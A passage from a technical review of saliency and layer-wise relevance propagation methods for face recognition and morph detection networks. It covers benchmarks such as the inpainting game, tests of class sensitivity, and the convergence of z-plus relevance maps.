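Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the redrawn nose covers 500 of them. A limit of 1 per cent on false alarms allows 95 of the 9,500 pixels outside the nose. If a map ranks both eyes above the nose, the eye pixels could account for all 95 before any nose pixel is counted.

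### Excitation backpropagation and its variants

Williford and colleagues compared five methods. None is called LRP, but one of them, excitation backpropagation, is LRP under another name. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a random walk that starts at an output unit and moves down through the network. At each unit, the walk moves to one of the inputs that contribute positively, with a probability proportional to that input's contribution. The map shows how likely the walk is to pass through each location.

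*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that these probabilities are the shares that the z-plus rule uses. In the small network with an eye, a nose and a hair pixel, a walk from A ends at each pixel with a probability of one third, which is the pixel's earlier z-plus relevance of 2 divided by the logit of 6. The scores for excitation backpropagation are therefore evidence about LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer. They provide little evidence about LRP-0 or composite LRP, which treat negative contributions differently.

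Zhang and colleagues also introduced a contrastive form, meant to separate closely related classes. It adds a second walk from an imaginary output whose weights are the negatives of the chosen output's, subtracts the resulting map from the original and keeps only the positive values. In the small network, B has a weight of −1 on the first hidden unit and 2 on the second. The walk for B passes through the second unit and reaches the nose with probability 1/3 and the hair with probability 2/3. The walk for "not B" passes through the first unit and reaches the eye with probability 2/3 and the nose with probability 1/3. Subtracting gives −2/3 for the eye, 0 for the nose and 2/3 for the hair, so only the hair stays on the map.

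This resembles the earlier composite map for B, which was −0.67, 1.67 and 4. But the contrastive form gives the evidence for and against B equal weight, even though the evidence for B was six times as large. A small amount of opposing evidence can therefore cancel much of the map. On faces, the contrastive maps are unstable and sometimes mark the background. To address this, a truncated form keeps only the parts of the contrastive map where the plain map is strong.

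A matcher has no output unit for a named person, so Williford and colleagues adapted these methods using a triplet loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|p-m\|^2 - \|p-n\|^2 + \alpha\big)$$

Here $p$, $m$ and $n$ are the embeddings of the probe, mate and nonmate, and $\alpha$ is a fixed margin, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the LRP rules. The loss is zero when the probe is closer to the mate than to the nonmate by at least that margin.

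The paper introduces the last two methods. Subtree excitation backpropagation calculates the gradient of the triplet loss at every unit in the network and selects the units with the largest gradients. It then makes an excitation map from each selected unit and averages the maps, weighted by the gradients. DISE covers two small patches of the probe at a time, mostly in areas where an excitation map is strong. It gives more weight to patches that, when covered, make the probe less similar to the mate and more similar to the nonmate.

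### Scores by method and network

The networks were a ResNet-101 trained by Williford and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on the VGGFace2 dataset, and the shallower LightCNN. The table gives the percentage of triplets in which the identity flipped, first with 1 per cent false alarms and then with 5 per cent.

| Method | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | LightCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation (z-plus) | 14.3 / 62.6 | 9.2 / 49.9 | 2.7 / 30.7 |
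| Contrastive | 13.2 / 45.4 | 19.5 / 52.0 | 12.1 / 52.6 |
| Truncated contrastive | 16.7 / 58.2 | 20.5 / 53.6 | 13.5 / 55.7 |
| Subtree | 27.4 / 79.2 | 28.5 / 73.5 | 25.0 / 64.3 |
| DISE | 43.8 / 81.6 | 44.3 / 76.1 | 20.2 / 58.7 |

Plain excitation backpropagation came last on ResNet-50 and LightCNN at both limits. On ResNet-101 it did slightly better than the contrastive form at the strict limit and clearly better at the looser limit. DISE did best on the two deeper networks, and the subtree method did best on LightCNN.

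The design of the test probably explains part of DISE's lead. DISE alters pixels and measures how the match changes, and the game scores maps in nearly the same way. Williford and colleagues also found that filling DISE's patches with a blurred image scored better in the game than filling them with grey, so they had feedback from the benchmark while designing the method. The gap between the plain and subtree forms is harder to explain this way, because neither form covers any pixels.

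The scores for single regions show where the z-plus maps fail. On ResNet-101, with 1 per cent false alarms, the results were as follows.

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Eyebrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation (z-plus) | 56.5 | 20.8 | 1.0 |
| Subtree | 50.3 | 74.0 | 6.5 |
| DISE | 62.7 | 69.1 | 72.3 |

The plain method beat the subtree method when the eyes had changed. This seems to be because its ResNet-101 maps mark the eyes and nose whichever nonmate is in the triplet, rather than because it detected the change. Adding a sixth entry to the benchmark, a fixed drawing of two eyes and a nose used for every photograph, would show how much of the plain method's score depends on the network.

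### Why a map of the eyes and nose was too general

Williford and colleagues accept that these maps show areas the network uses to recognise faces. But they object that matchers rely on the nose and the area around the eyes for almost everyone, so almost every match would come with the same map. A forensic examiner may want to know why a system returned one person and not a near lookalike, and a map that is the same for both candidates can't explain the choice.

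To use the earlier toy scorer as an example, the examiner is asking about the mole, but the map shows the forehead. The same objection applies to the VGGFace maps in the study by Crawford and colleagues.

The subtree method avoids this problem by starting from units inside the network. Williford and colleagues made maps from the most active unit in each layer of ResNet-101. Units near the embedding gave one area covering the eyes and nose, units in the middle layers gave separate parts such as the nose or mouth, and units near the image gave small details. However, the subtree method found the eyebrows in only 6.5 per cent of cases at the strict limit, compared with 94.2 per cent at the looser one. Williford and colleagues attribute this to the network not representing the eyebrows separately from the eyes. Any method that passes relevance back through such units, including LRP, could have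 the same difficulty.

They also compared maps for many real faces, without inpainting. Almost no activity fell on the outline of the head, and they saw no network that used the hair or chin. This agrees with the impression from the VGGFace maps that face-trained networks depend mostly on internal features. The maps did not highlight moles or other marks that human examiners look for, but they can be too coarse to show a mole even if the network uses it. Different poses of the same person also produced different maps.

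*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) criticizes the use of triplets because the regions where a probe most resembles its mate may not be those where it least resembles the nonmate. It proposes separate maps for the probe-mate and probe-nonmate pairs. The inpainting game mostly avoids this problem because its mate and nonmate are identical outside one region. Real lookalikes differ slightly across the whole face, so a method that performs well in the game may do less well on them.

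The benchmark is also laborious to build, as *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes. The paper describes an older alternative, the "hiding game", which covers the least important pixels first and works on ordinary face datasets. But in that test the decisive region is not known in advance, and the problem of showing a network faces with pieces missing returns.

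### Replacing morphed pixels with genuine ones

A second experiment, in *Focused LRP* (Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert, 2021), did test ordinary LRP, but on a different task, detecting morphed faces. A morph blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both, so that they could share a passport. The network has only two outputs, "morph" and "genuine", and has to detect traces of image editing rather than recognize anyone.

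Seibold and colleagues collected about 2,000 genuine photographs and made the same number of morphs. They used 70 per cent for training, 20 per cent for testing and the rest for validation, and kept each person in only one set. Their detector was a VGG-A network, a shallower relative of VGG-16, and they pretrained it on ImageNet. The detector missed 4.9 per cent of the morphs and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the genuine faces. For their LRP maps, they combined rules in the same way as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for their age and gender maps.

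Morphing software warps the two source photographs until their features line up, then blends them. Seibold and colleagues kept the aligned photographs, which gave them an unblended version of every pixel. They selected the most relevant few per cent of pixels in a morph, widened the selection slightly, softened its edges, and replaced those pixels with the corresponding ones from an aligned photograph. If the relevance map had marked traces of the blending, this replacement should remove them and lower the detector's confidence that the image was a morph.

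The result still looks like a face, unlike a photograph with grey squares on it. This matters because the network has only two classes and must assign even a strange-looking image to one of them, so its answer may mean very little. However, the aligned photographs have themselves been warped, so replacing pixels probably removes the traces of blending but not all the traces of warping.

In morphs that the detector had caught, replacing the pixels with the highest sensitivity changed the network's loss and error rate the most. Focused LRP, the method Seibold and colleagues proposed, came second, and ordinary LRP came last. This result counts against using LRP to find the pixels that would change a decision. However, the test favours sensitivity maps, because it measures how much the output changes and they are based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to changes in the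 input.

To find another explanation, Seibold and colleagues identified one group of units in the network that respond strongly to morphs and another that respond strongly to genuine faces. Replacing pixels in order of sensitivity raised the activity of the "genuine" units most but lowered the activity of the "morph" units least. Replacing them in the order given by Focused LRP lowered the activity of the "morph" units most. It seems that replacing pixels by sensitivity changed the decision largely by adding signs of a genuine face, while replacing them by Focused LRP removed more of the signs of morphing. However, Focused LRP starts from those same "morph" units, so it was almost certain to do well on this measure.

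### Focused LRP

Seibold and colleagues developed the method because earlier work had shown that LRP often marked parts of a morph without any artefacts. They blame the dense layers, which combine features in complicated ways. Focused LRP leaves these layers out and starts from the last pooling layer, a 7×7 grid with 512 channels:

1. At each of the 49 grid positions, look at how all 512 channels respond to the training images.
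2. For each channel, find the threshold at which it makes equally many mistakes on morphs and on genuine faces.
3. Keep the channel that separates the two classes best, provided that it responds more strongly to morphs. This leaves 49 units.
4. For a new image, give each unit a starting relevance equal to its activity, scaled according to its error rate.
5. Pass this relevance down to the pixels with the α2β1 and flat rules.

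Like the subtree method, Focused LRP avoids starting at the output, where the network has already combined evidence from the whole face. The subtree method chooses new units for every triplet, while Focused LRP chooses its 49 units once, from the training data.

One unit per position makes sense if each position represents its own part of the face. *FAME* reports that positions in the final grid of a fairly shallow face recognition network depended on the pixels beneath them, but that in deeper networks, positions in the top row drew on the centre of the face. VGG-A is shallow, so the assumption is probably reasonable there, but the recipe may need changing for a ResNet-101.

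The largest differences between LRP and Focused LRP occurred where the detector was wrong or unsure. Seibold and colleagues show three morphs that the detector misclassified as genuine faces. In the first, the left eye has visible artefacts, but LRP assigns most relevance to the right eye. In the second, the artefacts are around the nose, but LRP marks the eyes. In the third, LRP marks the left eye, while Focused LRP marks artefacts in the right eye and on the nose.

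In these cases, Focused LRP is clearly more helpful to a border guard inspecting a suspicious passport photograph. The cases are weaker evidence that LRP misdescribed the network. Three chosen pictures can't establish how often this happens, and the detector had not recognised any of them as a morph. LRP may have correctly shown that the visible artefacts contributed little to the "morph" score. Because Focused LRP ignores the dense layers, it can mark an artefact that the convolutional layers detected but the dense layers disregarded. It can therefore help find artefacts without explaining the network's decision.

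### What the two designs can test

In the inpainting game, the experimenter knows that the nose was changed and the cheeks were not, and can therefore tell when a map is wrong. The morph test has no such standard, because blending affects the whole inner face. Seibold and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know which regions, or how many, would have to change in the best case, so their test can rank methods against each other but can't show whether the best of them is good.

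The game is also more closely connected to identity, though only for pairs that differ in one region. Doing well shows that a method can find a small distinguishing feature, but not that it divides the total score sensibly among all the features of an ordinary face. The original benchmark includes no scores for any form of LRP with signed relevance, so its results are not evidence for or against the composite maps that most face studies use.

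Morphing only one feature, such as an eye or the mouth, has some of the advantages of both designs, because all the blending traces lie in a known place and the network can be one for which LRP maps are available. In later experiments with these partial morphs, most of the relevance in a VGG-A detector's ordinary LRP maps fell on the eye when an eye was morphed, but less than a quarter fell on the mouth when the mouth was morphed. With Focused LRP, more of the relevance fell on the morphed mouth, though over half still fell elsewhere.

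### Known regions in newer work

Recent face datasets with known regions mostly serve other purposes. *RLDF* (2026) contains deepfakes in which only the eyes, nose, mouth or some combination has changed, but it evaluates 13 deepfake detectors, not explanation maps. *Attention IoU* (2025) does evaluate maps, comparing Grad-CAM with hand-drawn outlines of hair, noses and other features for 17 facial attributes. But a network could predict hair colour from something other than the hair, so a low score might mean either that the map is wrong or that the network is using a shortcut.

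The closest recent counterpart for LRP is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, in which Delzer and Bender (2026) planted the shortcut themselves. They added a watermark to the bottom right corner of celebrity photographs and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise smiles in them. In one version of the data, the watermark was bold on 98 per cent of the smiling faces and faint on 98 per cent of the others. Only 16 of the 800 training images contradicted the pattern.

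In the published LRP maps, a bold watermark has strong positive relevance for "smiling", and in some pictures the mouth has hardly any. In one picture of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth counts towards "not smiling" and the watermark counts against it. These signs would be expected if the network had learned the shortcut. They are useful to see because masking tests that rank pixels by absolute value can't check them.

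The example is still an easy one because the watermark lies in a corner, well away from the mouth. Telling the eyebrows from the eyes requires much finer maps. The maps are also selected illustrations that were not scored, and the network could use the mouth as well as the watermark.

Anyone who rebuilds the inpainting game with current image generators also has to check that the rest of the face stays the same. Many of these generators compress and reconstruct the whole picture, even when asked to change only one small area. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traces faint differences across entire inpainted images to this process. A face matcher might not respond to these differences, but a morph or deepfake detector could. A relevance map that marked the cheeks would then be correct, even though only the nose was meant to change. Pasting the original pixels back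 outside the redrawn region removes the problem.

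## Whether the map depends on the identity being explained

A map that explains why a network identified someone as A should differ from the map for person B on the same photograph. It should also change when random numbers replace the readout's weights, because the network then no longer recognises anyone. A method whose maps change in both cases is class-sensitive. Without class sensitivity, a map may still show which parts of a face the network's filters respond to, but not which of those parts counted towards A. In the inpainting game, the z-plus maps for one network marked the eyes and nose whoever the nonmate was, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this.

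Correct maps for two people can look alike because the same features can contribute heavily to both logits. In the earlier toy scorer, the forehead contributed 10 to both people's logits, so a correct map of either logit has to mark it. *Why Not Other Classes?*, by Wang and Wang, gives a general version of this example. If the weight on feature $i$ rises by the same amount $\delta$ for every class, every logit rises by $\delta x_i$ and the softmax probabilities don't change, but the feature's relevance changes by $\delta x_i$ in every map. Still, the maps shouldn't be practically identical for any two people on the list, since the readout has to weight features differently to tell people apart.

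### Why z-plus maps converge

For a given photograph, applying the z-plus rule to a layer amounts to multiplying the relevance by a fixed matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share that unit $j$ passes to its input $i$. No entry is negative, and every column adds up to one. If $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are the matrices of the layers, counted from the pixels upwards, and $r_c$ is the relevance that identity $c$ places on the units of the top layer, the map is

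$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_c .$$

The identity enters only through $r_c$, at the far end of the chain. Sixt and colleagues show what the chain does to it:

1. Each column of $Z_1$ is the pattern of pixels to which one first-layer unit sends its relevance. The columns contain no negative numbers, so as arrows they all lie in the positive quadrant and span a cone there.
2. Each column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is a mixture of the columns of $Z_1$, with weights that are never negative. It must therefore lie inside the same cone.
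3. Every further matrix mixes the columns again. The cone narrows until all the columns point in nearly the same direction, $\bar c$.
4. A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank one and can be written as $\bar c\,\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any vector $r$ gives $\bar c\,(\gamma^T r)$, which is the same pattern $\bar c$ times a number.

At that point, the choice of identity can change only the map's scale and sign. Each column of the z-plus matrices adds up to one, so the total relevance stays equal to its starting value, the logit, which sets both the scale and the sign.

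A chain with two pixels, an eye and some hair, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Person A's relevance starts entirely on the first unit of the top layer, and person B's entirely on the second. The table gives the resulting maps for a starting relevance of 1. The last column gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern.

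| Layers | Map for A (eye, hair) | Map for B (eye, hair) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.720, 0.280 | 0.560, 0.440 | 0.957 |
| 4 | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.650, 0.350 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.666, 0.334 | 0.999999 |

After one layer, B's map correctly puts more relevance on the hair than on the eye. After two, it puts more on the eye, as A's does. If the logits were 10 for A and 6 for B, then after eight layers A's map would have about 6.67 on the eye and 3.33 on the hair, and B's would have about 4.00 and 2.00. The maps would then differ only in scale, and most software removes that difference by dividing each map by its largest value before drawing it.

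Negative entries can keep the maps from converging. If the matrix had 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, its columns would still add up to one, but after two layers A's map would be 5 and −4 and B's would be −4 and 5. With every layer, the values grow in magnitude and the maps move further apart. This is a small example of the noise problem of LRP-0.

The theorem applies to an infinite product of matrices that settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two units have orthogonal columns when they share no inputs, which is common in convolutional layers because units far apart depend on different patches. Convergence in these layers is local at first and spreads only as the patches overlap. The speed of convergence also matters because VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with sizes taken from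 VGG-16, treating each convolution as if its filters were one pixel wide. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns were the same up to rounding error.

### Random logits and random weights

Sixt and colleagues then tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs. In the random-logit test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one VGG-16 example, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were indistinguishable by eye.

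The randomisation test follows a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down, and compares each new map with the original. The same methods again scored close to 1, even when some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole z-plus map, as expected if the identity controls only a single multiplier. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the inverted map with the original and kept the higher score.

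Their third test measures convergence directly. It places two random sets of relevance values on the same layer, passes both down by the rule being tested, and computes their cosine similarity at each layer below. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT converged to a similarity of at least 0.99. The z-plus rule was among the fastest, and its median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

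The α2β1 rule also converged, although it allows negative relevance. With the more extreme setting α5β4, convergence on VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output with its output for a reference image, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other in the linear layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation because they changed only the suspected cause.

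An earlier explanation, that the ReLUs and pooling layers determine where relevance can flow whatever the class, fits less well. LRP-0 sends relevance through the same active units and pooling winners, but its maps do change with the class. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) proposed this explanation in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* after finding that z-plus maps hardly depend on the class. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, their maps for the three highest-scoring classes and for a group of ten randomly chosen classes were almost identical.

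Sixt and colleagues point out that researchers could easily miss the problem, because most ImageNet photographs show a single object and researchers can always blame a strange map on the network. Face datasets have the same weakness, because a map that marks the eyes and nose looks plausible for whichever person the network predicts.

### What composite LRP can and cannot redraw

Most LRP studies of faces use composite LRP, so the z-plus results don't apply to them directly. LRP's developers recommended composite LRP with class sensitivity in mind. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows LRP maps of VGG-16's outputs for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" on a photograph containing both animals. The two maps mark the same areas when the αβ rule is used in every layer, but with composite LRP each map marks the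 right animal and gives the other negative relevance.

Sixt and colleagues partly confirm this. On VGG-16, composite maps changed when they randomised the network's weights. The relevance didn't converge in the dense layers, where the signed rule applies, but began to converge as soon as it reached the convolutional layers. The dense layers seemed to make whole areas of the maps stronger or weaker without changing the detail within them. Composite LRP didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer and averages over all positions just before it.

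The limit is easier to see in a formula. Suppose convergence below VGG-16's last pooling layer is so strong that all 512 channels at position $g$ of its 7×7 grid spread their relevance over the pixels in the same pattern, $d_{pg}$. The map for identity $c$ is then approximately

$$R_p^{(c)} \approx \sum_{g=1}^{49} \rho_g^{(c)}\, d_{pg},$$

where $\rho_g^{(c)}$ is the total relevance that the dense layers send to that position. The identity controls 49 numbers, some of which may be negative, instead of one number for each of 25,088 features. This is an idealisation, because convergence in a real network is incomplete and the 49 patterns overlap.

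Such a method can easily separate a cat and a dog in different parts of a picture by raising the relevance of one area and lowering that of the other. Two identities explained on one photograph, however, always occupy the same area. A composite map can still show that the network relies on hair and eyes to different degrees for identities A and B. But if one channel responds to the shape of an eyelid and favours A, while another at the same position responds to the iris and favours B, both maps may show the same mixture of eyelid and iris with different strengths. Claims about regions of the face are therefore safer than claims about individual pixels.

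### Another reading of the stable face maps

In the study by Crawford and colleagues, the maps were stable when only the readout differed and changed more when the pretraining differed. A method that ignored the readout would produce the same pattern.

This is an inference from the tests on ImageNet networks, since nobody has measured convergence in the face networks. The stability may arise because the networks rely on the same features, because LRP responds too weakly to the readout, or for both reasons. Crawford and colleagues' results rule out the possibility that LRP is completely insensitive to the readout, because the maps of the ImageNet gender networks varied noticeably between initialisations.

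Two details make it hard to say how much the map depends on the identity being explained. Crawford and colleagues report using composite LRP from the iNNvestigate software library, but not which rules they assigned to which layers, which matters because α1β0 converges faster than α2β1. They also ranked pixels by absolute relevance for masking. If a new readout turns a region from evidence for one answer into equally strong evidence against it, the signed map reverses there but the mask stays the same. Masks could therefore transfer well between identity and gender networks even if the signed maps disagreed.

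### All 101 identities on one photograph

Crawford and colleagues made one map per network for each photograph, so their data contain no pair of maps for two identities on the same photograph from the same network. Making such maps would be cheap, at one backward pass per identity. The comparison could run as follows:

1. Compute a signed map for every identity on one photograph, without scaling the maps separately.
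2. Correlate all 5,050 pairs of maps, counting only pixels on the face.
3. Divide each map into a blurred part and the remaining fine detail, and correlate these separately.
4. Cover small patches of the face one at a time and record the change in all 101 logits.
5. Replace the readout with random weights and repeat the first three steps.

The second step has a precedent in *CASE* (2025), which measures how many of the highest-scoring features two maps share when they explain different labels for the same image. *CASE* found heavy overlap for Grad-CAM but didn't test LRP.

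High correlations between the maps wouldn't by themselves prove that LRP is at fault, because the 101 identities may really share most of their evidence. Covering patches of the image, as in the fourth step, provides a check that doesn't depend on LRP's rules. If covering the nose lowers everyone's logit by a similar amount, similar maps are correct. If it lowers A's logit and raises B's, but both maps give the nose the same positive relevance, LRP is at fault. Covering patches has the drawbacks of any masking test, but the logits for all identities come from the same altered image, so comparing them is fairer than comparing logits from different photographs.

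The random readouts show how much of the agreement between maps comes from the features alone. If maps from two trained readouts correlate at 0.95 and maps from a trained and a random readout correlate at 0.93, hardly any of the agreement comes from what the readouts have learned. If the correlation with random readouts were 0.3, the agreement between trained ones would be much more informative. The 49-number formula predicts high correlations in the fine detail even where the blurred maps differ.

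### Subtracting the other identities

Another response is to remove whatever the maps for different classes have in common. Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP for this purpose. It makes a second map for the opposite of the chosen class and subtracts it:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max\big(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}\big)$$

They tried two ways of defining the opposite of the chosen class. One divides the class score evenly among all the other classes, and the other reverses the sign of the chosen class's readout weights, much as contrastive excitation backpropagation does. The maps for the class and its opposite start with the same total relevance, so one can be subtracted from the other without rescaling. In photographs containing zebras and elephants, ordinary z-plus maps marked both animals regardless of which was being explained, while the contrastive maps marked the one being explained.

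The measured gain depended on the network. Gu and colleagues covered a 9×9 patch at each map's highest point and recorded the average fall in the score for the correct class.

| Patch chosen by | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP (z-plus) | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
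| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On VGG-16, the contrastive versions improved on ordinary LRP by only 3 to 5 per cent. Guided backpropagation did best, although its maps are also largely independent of the class. A map can highlight pixels that matter to the correct class without being specific to it, because the same pixels may matter to many classes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps. This is a serious limitation for face classification, because faces resemble each other far more than zebras resemble elephants.

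Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting one map from the other doesn't prevent their convergence. In the two-pixel chain, the difference between A's and B's maps after eight layers is 0.0007 for the eye and −0.0007 for the hair. The signs are right, but these values must be scaled up to be visible, and in a deep network rounding errors may be of similar size.

Dividing the opposite evenly among all other classes causes a further difficulty with long lists of people. Among 101 identities, a lookalike would make up only a hundredth of it. Wang and Wang instead weight each alternative by its probability once the chosen class is left out:

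$$R^{(t)}_{\text{weighted}} = R^{(t)} - \sum_{s \ne t} \alpha_s R^{(s)}, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \ne t} e^{z_k}}$$

With the logits of 8, 6 and 1 from the earlier softmax example, the weighted map for the first person is that person's original map minus 99.3 per cent of the second person's map and 0.7 per cent of the third's. For the toy scorer with two people, the weighted map gives the forehead 0, the eyebrow 0 and the mole 6, as an examiner would want. Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient-based methods, this weighted subtraction is equivalent, apart from scale, to explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit.

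Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments on a VGG-16 fine-tuned to distinguish 200 bird species, a task closer to face identification than telling cats from dogs is. They chose photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Ordinary maps for the top two species differed mainly in intensity, while the weighted maps were almost complementary. This is expected because, with two dominant classes, each weighted map is roughly one map minus the other.

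Their blurring test is better evidence. They kept only the areas that a map marked as positive for a species, blurred the rest, and measured the species' probability relative to its rival. One method they tried, linear approximation, is equivalent to LRP-0 stopped at a late convolutional layer. With that method's ordinary maps, the average relative probability of the top species fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.695, even though only areas marked as positive for it stayed sharp. With weighted maps, it rose to 0.789. For the second species, it rose from 0.288 to 0.560 with ordinary maps and to 0.738 with weighted ones.

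The same subtraction would work for composite LRP on faces, and it needs only one backward pass. Because the lower layers pass on fixed fractions of relevance, one can subtract identity B's relevance from A's at the readout and propagate the difference backward. The resulting map would show why the network chose A over B much more directly than a map of A's logit. But the difference still passes through the converging convolutional layers, so the map would probably show the right region with unreliable detail.

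### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend methods like LRP against this kind of evidence. Several of them had worked on the original LRP paper. They start from a contradiction between two tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than gradient-based methods in the randomisation test, but clearly better when they replaced highly relevant regions with blurred copies.

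One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. The SSIM of two image patches $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is close to zero and the map appears to have changed completely. A random-number generator would therefore score almost perfectly without any information about the network. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps LRP-0 in the same way.

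Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, no readout, trained or random, can make the patch relevant. They randomised only the layers above the twelfth in a VGG-16 and made composite LRP maps with five sets of random weights. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish kept their relevance, while a lake and some grass remained irrelevant.

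Strong features also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues' second theorem concerns two equal-sized groups of units that feed into a unit with random weights, where the first group's outputs are at least ten times as large as the second's. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group outweighs it is about 3 per cent or less. Randomising the upper layers changes the network's answer, but not which parts of the image activate it most.

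These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM scores, though Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a map at all. They don't answer the case against the z-plus rule, because its maps were nearly identical for different classes in an intact network, and the argument about matrix products doesn't depend on SSIM. The criticism of the test is more relevant to composite LRP on faces, because any faithful method should produce some of the stability that Crawford and colleagues observed with frozen convolutional layers.

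### Why insensitive maps can pass masking tests

Masking a map's top pixels can do a lot of damage to the network's answer even when the map hardly depends on the class. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain both facts by arguing that rules such as z-plus, which drop negative terms during the backward pass, recover the parts of the input that the network's active units respond to.

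Their argument starts with a layer of random filters. A ReLU unit is active only if its weights, seen as an arrow, point within 90 degrees of the input. Suppose the input points along 0 degrees and the active units have arrows of equal length at 0, 45 and −45 degrees. The three arrows add up to one at 0 degrees, the same direction as the input. The ordinary gradient adds them with positive and negative signs that come from the layers above. If the arrow at 45 degrees gets a negative sign, the sum points to about −55 degrees. Leaving that arrow out, as the modified rules would, gives −22.5 degrees, which is closer to the input.

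The result approaches the input itself when there are many random filters pointing in all directions. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove this for one hidden layer and argue that each aligned layer helps the layer below it align. Randomising the weights in the upper layers doesn't disturb this process, so the map stays largely the same. Its highest-scoring pixels feed many active units, so covering them disrupts the network's answer. Trained weights filter the picture further, removing background that the upper layers don't use.

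To test their account against that of Sixt and colleagues, they removed most of the weights in the upper layers of a VGG-16 instead of randomising them. In a dense layer, they kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs. The maps then lost much of their content, which they take as evidence against the rank-one explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because removing nearly all the weights can leave columns that are empty or share no inputs, and the theorem explicitly excludes those cases.

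Zheng, Sang and Xu also started maps from either the strongest or the weakest tenth of the active units in a layer. In the higher layers, both starting points gave practically the same map. This counts against Binder and colleagues' emphasis on large activations, but it is what a rank-one product would produce. The two explanations are compatible for the z-plus rule, and the alignment account also covers methods such as guided backpropagation, whose matrices can contain negative entries. Zheng, Sang and Xu tested LRP only in its z-plus form, so it is still unclear how far their account applies to composite maps.

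A steep masking curve can't show that a map depends on the identity being explained. Eyes, nostrils and brows excite many filters in almost any photograph of a face, so covering them would lower the score for person A even if the map had been made for person B. A more specific test would mask A's photograph once using the map for A and once using the map for B, then compare the falls in A's logit. If the falls were the same, the map for A would have found pixels that matter for recognising faces in general, with no sign that they matter for A in particular.

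## Comparison with human judgements of faces

How well a relevance map agrees with a person's judgement of a face depends both on how well the map describes the network and on how closely the network's way of recognising faces resembles the person's. If a network recognises people by their hairline, a faithful map of it will look wrong to someone who goes by the eyes. The same person will find a map that marks the eyes in every photograph sensible, even if the network doesn't use the eyes at all.

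Correlations show how loose the connection is. Let $r_{MH}$ be the correlation between a map and the pixels that people use, $r_{NH}$ the correlation between the pixels that the network and people use, and $r_{MN}$ the correlation between the map and the pixels that the network uses. Only the last measures faithfulness, and the other two merely limit it:

$$r_{MN} = r_{MH}\,r_{NH} \pm \text{at most } \sqrt{(1-r_{MH}^2)(1-r_{NH}^2)}$$

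If a relevance map has a correlation of 0.8 with human judgements, and what the network uses has a correlation of 0.5 with those same judgements, the correlation between the map and what the network uses could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92.

### Second choices from two networks

Crawford and colleagues wanted to know whether their ImageNet or their VGGFace networks came closer to human judgements of faces. They considered showing people the masked photographs, but decided against it because that requires a calibrated set-up and a lot of testing time. Instead, they treated the person with the second-highest logit for each target face as the most similar to the target, according to the network.

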